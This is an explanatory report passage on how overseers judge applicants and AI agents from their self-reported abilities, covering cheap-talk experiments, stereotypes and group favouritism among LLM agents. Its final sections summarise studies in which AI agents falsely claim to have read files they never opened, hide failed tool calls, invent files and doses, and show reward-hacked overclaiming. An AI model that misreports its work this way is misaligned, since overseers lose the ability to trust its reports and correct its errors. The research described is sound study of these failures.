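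Overseers were right to prefer applicants who stated a score, since those who did had solved about two more sums than those who didn't. They judged other cues less well. Applicants who mentioned their mathematical ability were hired almost twice as often as those who didn't (28% against 15%), although their scores were, if anything, slightly lower. Applicants who appealed to trust had slightly higher scores but were hired less often. Neither difference in scores was statistically significant, so it is safest to treat both cues as uninformative, though mentioning ability may still have helped applicants get hired. Only 25 applicants mentioned ability, and seven of them were hired.

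### Did overseers really ignore exact figures?

The bottom row of the first table is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. In the Number treatment, sending the highest profitable claim raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 21 percentage points, almost exactly as much as in the Interval treatment, where Zhang and Bayer say the claims did convey information. If overseers in the Number treatment couldn't use the claims, sending the highest profitable one shouldn't have helped.

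Both results could be true if overseers decide in two steps. They might first use their own score to judge whether they need help, and only then compare the claims to decide whom to hire. In that case, the claims gave overseers information only about which applicant to prefer.

The 21 points may also be too high. Whether a claim counts as profitable depends on the overseer's own score, so weak overseers receive more profitable claims, and they are also readier to hire. The analysis of who gets the job doesn't adjust for this. It also seems to include the seven applicants who had withdrawn, since its sample of 78 is the full number of applicants in 39 groups. Those seven could neither send the highest claim nor get the job, so including them would make the link between the two look stronger. A more direct check would be to count how often the overseers who hired picked the higher claim, but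 the paper doesn't give that count, and only 11 overseers hired in the Number treatment.

The evidence that overseers ignored the figures is also thin. The standard error is 16 points, so one profitable claim could have lowered the chance of hiring by as much as 30 points or raised it by as much as 31. For two profitable claims, the estimated effect is a sizeable 24 points. The definition of "profitable" also adds some noise because it leaves out improvement from practice, which participants correctly expected. Suppose an overseer with a score of 12 sums believes an applicant's claim of 14 and expects the applicant to reach 17 in the second round. Hiring that applicant makes sense, but the paper doesn't count the claim as profitable.

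The paper's argument depends on the differences between treatments. If we treat the estimates as independent, the effect of a single profitable claim was about 26 points larger with ranges than with exact figures (standard error about 22), which is compatible with no difference. The effect was about 67 points larger with free text than with exact figures (standard error about 21), which is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that overseers responded more to free text than to exact figures, but little reason to think that they responded more to ranges.

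### Gender and ethnicity

Zhang and Bayer report that stereotypes affected hiring only in the Number treatment. In that treatment, applicants with an Asian avatar were 19 to 25 points more likely to get the job than those with a non-specific one, depending on which other variables the analysis included. Applicants of the overseer's own gender were 16 points less likely to get it than those of the opposite gender. Zhang and Bayer interpret this to mean that overseers who can't use the claims rely on whatever else they can see.

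The preference for the opposite gender came mainly from women hiring men. No woman in the Number treatment hired a woman. Zhang and Bayer suggest that overseers hire when they think poorly of their own score, and that some women wrongly took their own score as typical of women. Men and women did equally well at the task. The paper doesn't report scores by ethnicity, so we can't tell whether favouring Asian avatars was a mistake.

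These findings all depend on the same 11 hires. The result for Asian avatars is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large up to one time in ten. The paper's table has 22 estimates for gender and ethnicity across the three treatments. Four of them meet that threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. One of the four is a preference for women in the Text treatment, which the paper attributes to women having written more about their mathematical ability.

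Zhang and Bayer also don't test whether stereotypes mattered more in one treatment than in another, so their results can't establish that they did. In the Interval treatment, applicants of the overseer's own gender were 12 percentage points less likely to get the job. That estimate isn't significant, but it differs by only four points from the one that is. For Asian avatars, the gap between the Number and Interval treatments is about 19 points, with a standard error of about 15. It is plausible that overseers rely more on stereotypes when applicants' claims are useless, but this experiment is too small to establish it, and studies designed to measure stereotypes are a better guide.

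### What delegation gained

Zhang and Bayer measure each group's performance by an efficiency ratio, which is the overseer's final score divided by the best score available in the group. If an overseer ended up with half as many solved sums as the best person could solve, the ratio would be 0.5. The ratio excludes the bonus because it only moves money between participants. They compare the actual ratio with two hypothetical ones: the ratio without any delegation, and the ratio if overseers had known every score and hired only when they gained by it. The last two rows follow from these figures.

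| | Number | Interval | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0.641 | 0.690 | 0.713 |
| Actual choices | 0.728 | 0.814 | 0.843 |
| Choices with full information | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Gain over no delegation | 13.6% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 27% | 42% | 56% |

In the paper's headline comparison, the actual ratios were 11.8% higher with ranges than with exact figures, and 15.8% higher with free text. But overseers in the range and free-text treatments happened to be closer to the best member of their group before anyone sent a message, and this accounts for more than half of the headline advantage (first row). Measured against each treatment's own starting point, ranges and free text did equally well, and their lead over exact figures shrinks to between four and five percentage points.

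The last row is more favorable to the paper's conclusion, because the groups in the Text treatment had less room for improvement and used a larger share of it. With 39, 39 and 35 groups, the choice between these two measures matters about as much as the message space does. The paper's significance tests compare the actual ratios without adjusting for the unequal starting points.

The gains alone don't show that the claims were useful. The average second-round score is 16, so an overseer with 8 correct sums who picks an applicant blindly can expect $12 after the bonus. Delegation therefore helps weak overseers even if they ignore every message, as the theory also predicts. The experiment had no treatment in which overseers could hire but applicants couldn't send messages, so it couldn't measure what the messages added.

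In all three treatments, overseers hired too rarely. Zhang and Bayer set the bonus so that hiring would be worthwhile in about half of the groups, but the hiring rate was 28% with exact figures and with ranges, and 37% with free text. By contrast, in most earlier experiments with a single sender, receivers trusted messages too much.

*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2024) provides better evidence on free text. In the experiment, 74 participants each played 30 rounds of a game. A sender saw a secret number between −100 and 100 and sent a message to a receiver, who then tried to pick a number close to the secret one. The sender wanted the receiver to pick a number 80 above the secret number in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the rest. Some senders could only choose a number on a slider, while others could type freely.

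The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 when senders used free text and 0.47 when they used numbers. Minozzi and Woon had expected the reverse, because they thought that sliders pushed people into artificially precise claims and that natural language would bring behaviour closer to the theory. Senders got most of the benefit. In the rounds with the larger conflict of interest, they earned about $1.16 more with free text, while receivers earned only about $0.14 more, which is indistinguishable from zero. An overseer who lets agents describe themselves freely may learn more from them, but the agents may still get most of the benefit.

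### What rivals do to honesty

In Zhang and Bayer's Adelaide study, two applicants always competed for one job. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025) varied the number of competitors in *Project selection with biased advice*, a study at Florida State University. Two or three agents each held a project that was either good or poor, and each claimed to an overseer that it was one or the other. The overseer could accept one project or none. If the overseer accepted none, every agent drew a new project and the game continued. The overseer and the chosen agent each earned the value of the accepted project, and the other agents earned nothing.

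This game gives an agent with a poor project a selfish reason to admit it. In the baseline version, a good project paid $10, a poor one paid $2, and 90% of projects were poor. Suppose there are two agents and the rival is honest. An agent who lies about a poor project gets it accepted 95% of the time, for an expected $1.90. An agent who admits the project is poor reaches the next round if the rival's project is also poor, and then has an even chance of eventually winning $10, for an expected $4.50. Adding a third agent lowers the expected value of honesty to $2.70, because another agent is more likely to have a good project now. Lying still earns only about $1.81 on average, so honesty should survive, but the incentive for it is weaker.

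In fact, adding a third agent lowered the share of poor projects that agents reported truthfully by 13 percentage points among people who played once, and by 21 points among people who played ten times with changing partners. Agents told the truth about poor projects 70 to 80% of the time in treatments where the theory allows everyone to be honest, and still did so 40 to 50% of the time in treatments where it predicts meaningless messages.

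The second figure is similar to the rate of exact truth-telling in Adelaide, though agents here gave up little money by being honest. When a poor project paid $5 and there were two agents, for instance, lying was worth only 25 cents more than telling the truth if the other agent was honest. Truthfulness declined slowly over the ten games. Agents expected others to lie more than they did, and those who expected the most lying reacted most strongly to the incentives.

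In this experiment, between 52% and 58% of overseers accepted the first project that an agent called good. Another 20 to 25% rejected everything at first and accepted a good report later. A smaller group, 11 to 14%, rejected all projects for several rounds to see which agents ever admitted to a poor one, and then accepted a good report from an agent that had. An agent that sometimes admits to a poor project gives the overseer a reason to believe its good reports. This method needs repeated reports from the same agent, and it would lose its value if agents learned to start with a few admissions that did them little harm.

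Competition also changes what people take a claim to mean. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues studied promises, which differ from claims about ability because the sender can choose to make them true. A sender promised to share part of $10 if the receiver agreed to play, but was free to break the promise. In the laboratory, the average promise rose from $4.90 with one sender to $5.90 when two senders competed for the receiver. The amounts that senders handed over and the amounts that receivers expected barely changed.

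With one sender, a promise of $6 was rare and a bad sign, because more than half of the people who made it handed over nothing. The promise was common with two senders, and fewer than a fifth of those who made it did so. Casella and colleagues sum this up as "6 is the new 5". The inflated promises did no harm, because both sides understood the new scale. An overseer who didn't know how much competition an agent faced could easily misread the same promise.

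Exaggeration can persist or grow when the game is repeated. In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012), two senders with opposite biases advised a receiver over 24 to 32 rounds. In half of the design, the instructions called the senders lobbyists, on the theory that people expect lobbyists to lie. Those senders exaggerated more in the early rounds. By the last round the label no longer mattered, because senders in both conditions had settled into persistent exaggeration. Minozzi and Woon conclude that competition crowds out the aversion to lying. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) also reports that exaggeration grew over time and that communication broke down.

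Zhang and Bayer's applicants sent one message each and never found out whether a bolder one would have worked, whereas providers of AI agents can see which descriptions win jobs. This difference is probably the most important limit on the Adelaide result.

In theory, a second sender can help the receiver detect exaggeration if both senders know the same facts about several matters. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested a setting of this kind, in which full honesty is a stable equilibrium, but found full honesty only in particular versions of the game. Usually the senders exaggerated and the receiver learned part of the truth. Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, found that receivers did no better with two senders than with one, whether the senders' biases agreed or clashed. Receivers did learn more than theory predicts in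 either case, because senders exaggerated in a simple way and receivers discounted what they heard by about the right amount.

That kind of discounting depends on fairly consistent exaggeration. It would have failed with the three code-review agents, which inflated their claims by very different amounts. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), by contrast, adding a second sender gave receivers more information and raised their earnings. The senders in that study chose a device that produced evidence for the receiver, so receivers had more than the senders' word to rely on.

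## When do group stereotypes decide the choice?

Overseers usually know something about an applicant besides what it says, such as which company made an AI agent, or a person's gender or ethnicity. A group stereotype is a belief about an individual's ability based on the group the individual belongs to. The less overseers trust an applicant's own message, the more reason they have to rely on the stereotype.

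### The weighting formula

Edmund Phelps gave this idea its standard form in a 1972 article, *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*. Economists have since put much effort into testing the classical theories of discrimination in labour, housing and credit markets, according to Onuchic's *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022).

Suppose that ability *q* follows a normal distribution in each group, with mean $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$. An applicant's message is $m = q + b + u$, where *b* is the average inflation and *u* is a random error with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The best estimate of the applicant's ability is then

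$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m, g] = \gamma\,(m - b) + (1-\gamma)\,\mu_g, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_u^2}.$$

The overseer subtracts the average inflation from the message, then takes a weighted average of the result and the group's mean. Uneven inflation raises $\sigma_u^2$, which lowers the weight γ on the message and raises the weight on the group's mean. In the cheap-talk equilibrium, γ is zero, so an overseer choosing between applicants from visibly different groups would always prefer the applicant whose group has the higher mean.

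For example, suppose an overseer believes that code-review agents from maker X find 80% of bugs on average and those from maker Y find 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. After the overseer subtracts the average inflation from each agent's claim, an agent from X has a figure of 80% and one from Y has 85%.

| Source of the figure | Typical error | Weight on the figure, γ | Estimate for X's agent | Estimate for Y's agent |
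|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 100 planted bugs | 4 points | 0.86 | 80% | 83% |
| Claim, moderately uneven inflation | 10 points | 0.50 | 80% | 77.5% |
| Claim, very uneven inflation | 20 points | 0.20 | 80% | 73% |
| Cheap talk | Unlimited | 0 | 80% | 70% |

The overseer chooses Y's agent when the figures come from a test, but X's agent when the same figures come from a claim. The overseer chooses Y's agent only if the typical error is below about 7 points.

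If the overseer is right about the two makers, it can't do better with the information it has, but it will still misjudge some individual agents. An overseer that gets no message and always picks X ends up with the worse agent about one time in four.

If the overseer is wrong and agents from both makers find 75% of the bugs on average, Y's agents would still get about 46% of the jobs with the planted-bug test. They would get 31% with moderately uneven claims, 10% with very uneven ones and none with cheap talk. The overseer would have little reason to notice that its stereotype is false, because the mistake barely affects its own results. With moderately uneven claims, it lowers the share of bugs found per job by about half a percentage point. With cheap talk it makes no difference, because every choice is equally good on average.

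### Hiring for an arithmetic task

*How Stereotypes Impair Women's Careers in Science* (Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, 2014) tested a false stereotype on 191 undergraduates. Everyone added sets of four two-digit numbers for four minutes, a task men and women do equally well, and learned their own score. The computer then picked two people as candidates, and each of the others acted as an employer and hired one of them for a second round. Employers earned more if they hired the candidate who did better in that round, and candidates earned more if they were hired. The analysis covers only pairs with one man and one woman.

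| What employers knew | Hired the woman | Hired the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 34% | 45% |
| Appearance and each candidate's own forecast | 34% | 31% |
| Appearance and true first-round scores | 43% | 18% |

(The last figure follows from the article's counts, but its text gives about 9%.)

The forecasts were unverified and carried no penalty for being wrong. They still helped employers avoid weaker candidates, but they did not help women. When employers who had seen forecasts picked the weaker candidate, nine times out of ten they picked a man over a stronger female candidate.

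On average, men's forecasts exceeded their later scores by 2.28 sums, while women's fell short by 1.17. A man would therefore claim about three and a half more sums than a woman of equal ability.

Reuben and colleagues had some employers estimate both candidates' scores from appearance alone, then revise the estimates after seeing the candidates' forecasts. γ corresponds to how far an employer moved towards the forecast, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the forecast. It averaged 0.52, but 0.91 would have fitted the later scores best. A fifth of employers didn't move at all, and a third adopted the forecast outright. When employers saw true past scores instead of forecasts, the average was 0.71 and the best value was 0.92. Employers therefore gave too much weight to their first impressions in both cases.

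Employers did trust men's forecasts less than women's, with weights of about 0.48 for men's and 0.62 for women's. (The article's table swaps these two labels, but its text and the direction of the inflation both support this reading.) The gap should have been about 50% larger. Employers also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair men or women with words for science and maths. Those who linked men with science less strongly discounted men's forecasts by about the right amount relative to women's, while those with a stronger link hardly distinguished between the two.

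Suppose an employer is choosing between a man and a woman who will both solve 12 sums. The employer first expects 13 from him and 11 from her, about the average gap in the experiment. He forecasts 14.3 and she forecasts 10.8, in line with the average errors. After applying the average weights, the employer expects 13.6 from him and 10.9 from her, so the gap grows from 2 sums to 2.7. If the employer had instead learned that both solved 12 sums in the first round, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.6.

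Changing the weights can't solve the problem in this pair, because the man's forecast and the employer's first guess are both too high. The employer has to subtract a different *b* for each group before averaging, because a correction that ignores gender would leave the men's advantage in place.

The candidates bore most of the costs, as in the example with makers X and Y. When employers saw only the candidates' appearance, removing their bias would have raised their earnings by 0.1%, but women could expect to earn 19.4% less than men. Once employers had forecasts, interpreting them without bias would have raised employers' earnings by 7.3%.

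The 38 employers who saw forecasts before hiring judged only 15 mixed pairs, and those who revised their estimates judged 18, so a few unusually boastful men could have affected the results. But the table is based on 932 hiring decisions, far more than the 11 hires behind the avatar results in Adelaide. It is unclear whether professionals would do the same. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, a 2015 article, points out that this kind of bias is most likely when evaluators are inexperienced or have no information about competence.

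### Beliefs about who exaggerates

An employer who knows that men tend to overstate their ability could use that stereotype to correct their claims. *The Employer Bias* (Alamaa, 2025) studied what people believe about this. In Bologna, 192 participants acted as employers and judged 575 employees. The employees had spent four minutes decoding numbers into letters, then bet on their own rank among 18. Employers saw the true ranks, and half of them also saw the rank each employee had bet most on. All the employers then guessed each employee's gender for money.

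Employers who saw that an employee had underrated themselves were 18 percentage points more likely to guess "female" than employers who saw only the true rank. Those who saw that an employee had overrated themselves were 11 points less likely to. The stereotype had some truth, since by the paper's figures women made up about 56% of the employees who underrated themselves and 47% of those who overrated themselves. But that gap is about 9 points, while the gap in employers' guesses was nearly 30.

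These employers exaggerated the link between gender and overconfidence, while those in the arithmetic experiment made too little allowance for it. This may be because employers in Bologna could see the error and only had to guess who had made it. An employer who sees a claim but not the actual performance has to think of correcting the claim, and a belief that men are better at maths makes a man's high forecast look plausible. Alamaa's employers made no hiring decision, so her study can't show whether they would have corrected for gender when hiring.

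The study also shows that overseers can differ in how they expect people to rate themselves. Before seeing any bets, women in the employer role predicted that the rank employees bet most on would average 7.7, while men predicted 6.5. The true average was about 6.3. Two overseers with the same information could therefore discount the same claim by different amounts.

### When applicants believe the stereotype

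The weighting formula treats the message and the group as separate pieces of evidence, but they aren't separate if applicants apply the stereotype to themselves. *Strategic Incompetence and Gender Stereotypes* (Kingsuwankul, Rott and Oostrom, 2026) found that applicants did this in an experiment in Lyon where nobody wanted the job.

The analysis covers 440 people in groups of two men and two women, who could tell each other's gender from nicknames. Everyone took a trivia quiz, and the two best scorers in each group became high types. One member had to invest for the group, and before voting on who it should be, each member told the others how likely they were to be a high type. The investment succeeded 75% of the time if the investor was a high type and 25% if not. Each member received 240 points if it succeeded and 160 if it failed, but the investor alone bore a cost of 100.

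Half of the members were high types, so honest and accurate messages would have averaged 50%. In the first round with gender-neutral questions, people privately put their chances of being a high type at 61% on average but told the group 40%. People who didn't want to be chosen had reason to understate their ability, because about 95% of groups chose the person with the highest claim. An overseer who reads self-reports therefore needs to know whether the agent wants the task, since an agent that doesn't may understate its ability.

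Some quizzes covered topics that people associate with women, such as cooking, and others covered topics associated with men, such as repairs. Men and women scored about equally on both. In the first round, their claims didn't differ much either. In the second, after everyone had taken a quiz on a different kind of topic, men claimed 26% on the female-typed quiz and women claimed 40%. On the male-typed quiz, men claimed 41% and women claimed 26%.

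Most of the gap in claims came from what people privately believed about their chances, although Kingsuwankul and colleagues had expected people to use stereotypes as cover for lying. Men who took the female-typed quiz in the first round put their chances at 59%, while those who took it in the second put them at 43%. Allowing for these beliefs removes 68% of the gap on the female-typed quiz and 58% on the male-typed one. The researchers came up with their explanation for the delay, that people had to notice the stereotype first, after seeing the data.

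So a sincere claim can repeat the stereotype. If an overseer averages the claim with its own view of the group, it counts the same false belief twice. Asking applicants to be more honest wouldn't remove this error, because they believe what they say.

### How a stereotype can become accurate

A group belief may also be accurate only because overseers have acted on it. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen with small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learned from rewards. Each agent was good at either chopping wood or mining stone. It could sell what it had collected only if a buyer, also a neural network, correctly guessed which of the two it was offering. The buyer's only input was a 16-digit code that identified the agent.

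When the codes had nothing to do with skill, the buyer learned the agents individually, and its predictions matched their skills 95% of the time even with 300 agents. The researchers then gave agents codes that marked their group, and gave most members of each group the same skill. The buyer came to expect the majority's product from the minority too. Miners in a group of choppers found it harder to sell stone, and increasingly chopped wood, which they were bad at. As new agents replaced old ones, the pattern grew stronger, until minority agents mostly collected the resource they were unskilled at.

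By then the buyer's expectation matched their behaviour better than it had at the start, although their skills had not changed. Overseers of today's agents could produce a similar loop. If they avoid using a maker's agents for some kind of task, the maker earns less from that task and sees fewer of their failures, so it has less incentive to improve the agents and less information about what to fix. The simulation did not include self-reports or language models.

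### Group labels among language-model agents

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents at a time, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Favouritism is the points given to the agent's own group member minus the points given to the other group's member.

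When the agent had no history to go on and no stake in the outcome, the label mattered a lot. Among the twelve models with a sizeable label effect, median favouritism was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 once the agent could keep points for itself. The wording of the prompt was part of the cause. For one small model, deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter. An AI overseer picking a sub-agent often has no stake either, so the 6-point figure may be closer to its situation. But an overseer usually has a goal, which these agents lacked.

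When points were costly, what the agents had seen affected their choices more than the label did. A shared history added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents extended this favouritism to strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones, and the agents seem to copy what they saw groups do. When everyone in the invented history had split evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every OpenAI model. When the agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent did so too. GPT-6 Astra split evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds, but showed 5.6 points of favouritism after an invented history in which each group favoured itself.

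In another invented history, each group favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the other candidate had been generous. With group labels hidden, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. When Chen displayed the labels, two mid-sized models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, switched to slightly favouring their own group. When an agent saw a member of its own group caught cheating, it gave that member nothing on 14 of 15 models, but it usually treated the rest of the group much as before.

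The pattern resembles the weighting formula in that agents, at least those running on stronger models, treated strangers according to their group label and known individuals according to their record. However, the experiment measured how agents share points, and no agent made claims about its own ability. The results also depend on the prompt's wording, since a plain-prose version removed the history effect in some of the weaker models.

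### What a maker's name could tell an overseer

Chen's labels were arbitrary, so the study doesn't measure whether a well-known maker's name sways a choice. Under the formula, an overseer should put more weight on the group, and so on the maker's name, when messages are noisy or the group's members are alike. Agents that run the same version of a model with the same tools and instructions may be almost identical. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, the overseer should give a claim with a typical error of 10 points a weight of only 0.04. Even the 100-bug test should get only 0.2, provided the overseer knows the average for that version.

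Agents that share a maker are a much looser group. In Chen's test of a stingy insider against a generous outsider, favouritism among OpenAI's models ranged from +4.3 to −8.9 points. Their average was −3.2, close to the −3.0 average of the three Claude models. An overseer could have predicted a great deal about how an agent would treat the two candidates from its model, but almost nothing from its maker. Models from the same maker could be more alike in their ability at a given task, but that would have to be measured for each task.

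The provider's name may be more useful for correcting an agent's claims than for predicting its ability. Since providers write their agents' cards, inflation may well differ by provider, much as it differed by gender in the arithmetic experiment. An overseer that has measured ten of a provider's agents and found each claim about 20 points too high has good reason to subtract 20 points from the eleventh agent's claim.

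## How accurately do AI agents report their abilities and their work?

AI agents misreport their work even without the obvious incentive to exaggerate that comes from competing for a job. Agents that already have a task often claim to have read files they never opened, and they expect to succeed far more often than they do.

### Reviews with unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents large collections of files to review, then compared the agents' reports with the records of their actions. The tests, called OverclaimBench, consist of five tasks with planted defects:

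| Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A permission check covers only the first account |
| Check of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
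| Work plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Agents running on each of twelve models attempted every task 20 times, mostly using the model maker's own coding software. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts included a request to describe the scope of the review and no pressure to hide anything.

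Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent or one of its sub-agents had received at least one line that appears in no other file. When an agent had left files unopened, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared its final report with the list of those files and classified the report as admitting the gap, not mentioning it, or falsely claiming a full reading.

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It admitted this in 152 of them, didn't mention it in 213 and made a false claim in 409. Smyth and colleagues call both silence and false claims misleading, and together these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

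| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Kept silent | Claimed a full reading falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
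| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proof files in full after opening only one. GPT-5.6-terra misled more subtly, by omission. It truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, once reported honestly that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

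Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Those that skipped files without saying so missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. These figures pool all the tasks, so differences in difficulty may also explain some of the extra misses by agents that made false claims. But agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so skipping files clearly mattered too.

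An admission is therefore a useful warning to an overseer, but a report without one is less reliable than it appears. By the paper's counts, reviews that appeared complete missed about 45% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for reviews that were actually complete.

Smyth and colleagues also tested six of the models in another 1,200 runs, forbidding sub-agents in half and requiring them in the other half. Sub-agents raised the share of defects reported from 50% to 70% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. However, the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. The overall share of runs with a misleading report still fell, from 46% to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

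### How much the benchmark can tell an overseer

OverclaimBench doesn't measure intent, so an agent that lost track of which files it had opened gets the same verdict as one that lied. Its definition of an opened file is also lenient. In one run of the proof task, GPT-5.6-sol received only 57% of the lines but reported that it had read all 240 files, and the benchmark counted this as a complete review. Nor does the benchmark measure whether the work was correct. Smyth and colleagues describe agents that read a faulty proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form, and certified that they had checked every line. Such reports are inaccurate too, but the headline figures don't include them.

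The figures may be too harsh in other ways. The tasks asked for one-page briefs, and a competent reviewer might search for likely problems instead of opening every file. In that case, failing to mention unopened files is a milder fault than making a false claim. If we count only false claims, agents misled the reader in 52.8% of incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all runs.

The share of incomplete reviews comes straight from the records, so only the share of those that were misleading depends on the judge. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight more times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was silent or made a false claim, both of which count as misleading. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be repeating the same errors, and the paper reports no comparison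 with human verdicts. Even if a quarter of the "misleading" verdicts were mistaken, 60% of the incomplete reviews would still be misleading, so the main finding would hold. The ranking of models is less certain, because the judge comes from the same maker as the model with the lowest misleading rate.

The biggest limit is the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An overseer shouldn't expect the same rates when it asks an agent to fix one bug or review three files. False reports also occur in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues (2026), in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent acted against the developer's wishes.

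### Tasks that can't be completed

The OverclaimBench agents could have opened every file. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, instead gave agents tasks in which something made the requested work impossible. They tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 tasks of five types:

| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
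|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading files are broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answering without reporting the gap | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
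| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 61% | 0–83% |

In the two download tasks, agents also invented a file and presented it as the real one in 22% and 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues scored this leniently, counting any hint that the contents were artificial as honest. OpenAI's GPT-5 often invented files but labelled them as artificial.

The researchers call this behaviour "upward deception", after subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition requires only that the final report makes the agent's work look more successful than it was. But the records show that the agents had evidence of failure. One agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

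The overseer's instructions account for part of the problem. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent little room to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the average rate of unreported failures fell from 90% to 58%. In a separate test on the same models, telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem lowered the average from 75% to 35%. Overseers can therefore get more honest reports by asking for them and allowing answers that admit failure, though many failures still went unreported.

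### Why agents overclaim, and what developers disclose

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. If the people or programs that grade an agent see only its final message, a confident summary of unfinished work may score higher than an honest account. Agents may also have nearly always done what they reported during training, and so never learned the difference between finishing a task and announcing that they had finished. OverclaimBench doesn't test either explanation.

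According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This may have helped in similar situations. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 tasks that involved a nonexistent file, it reported the failure every time, but it concealed the failure in 63% of the tasks with broken reading tools. The newer GPT-5.6 models misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, so the training doesn't seem to have carried over to long reviews.

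Developers discuss false reports in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that OpenAI's examples include made-up research results, which the company attributes partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". OpenAI advises users to supervise the model's coding work, especially when it runs for a long time. OpenAI also discloses in the card that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, so users have a greater need for an accurate account of what the agent has done.

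Anthropic reports a different weakness in Mythos 5.1, which is more likely than recent Claude models to knowingly make false statements when its deployer tells it to in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). When an overseer hires an outside agent, the provider writes those instructions.

These disclosures are more credible than a developer's praise of its own agent because they could drive away customers. They are less useful for comparing developers, since each one decides what to test and publish.

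### Forecasts of success

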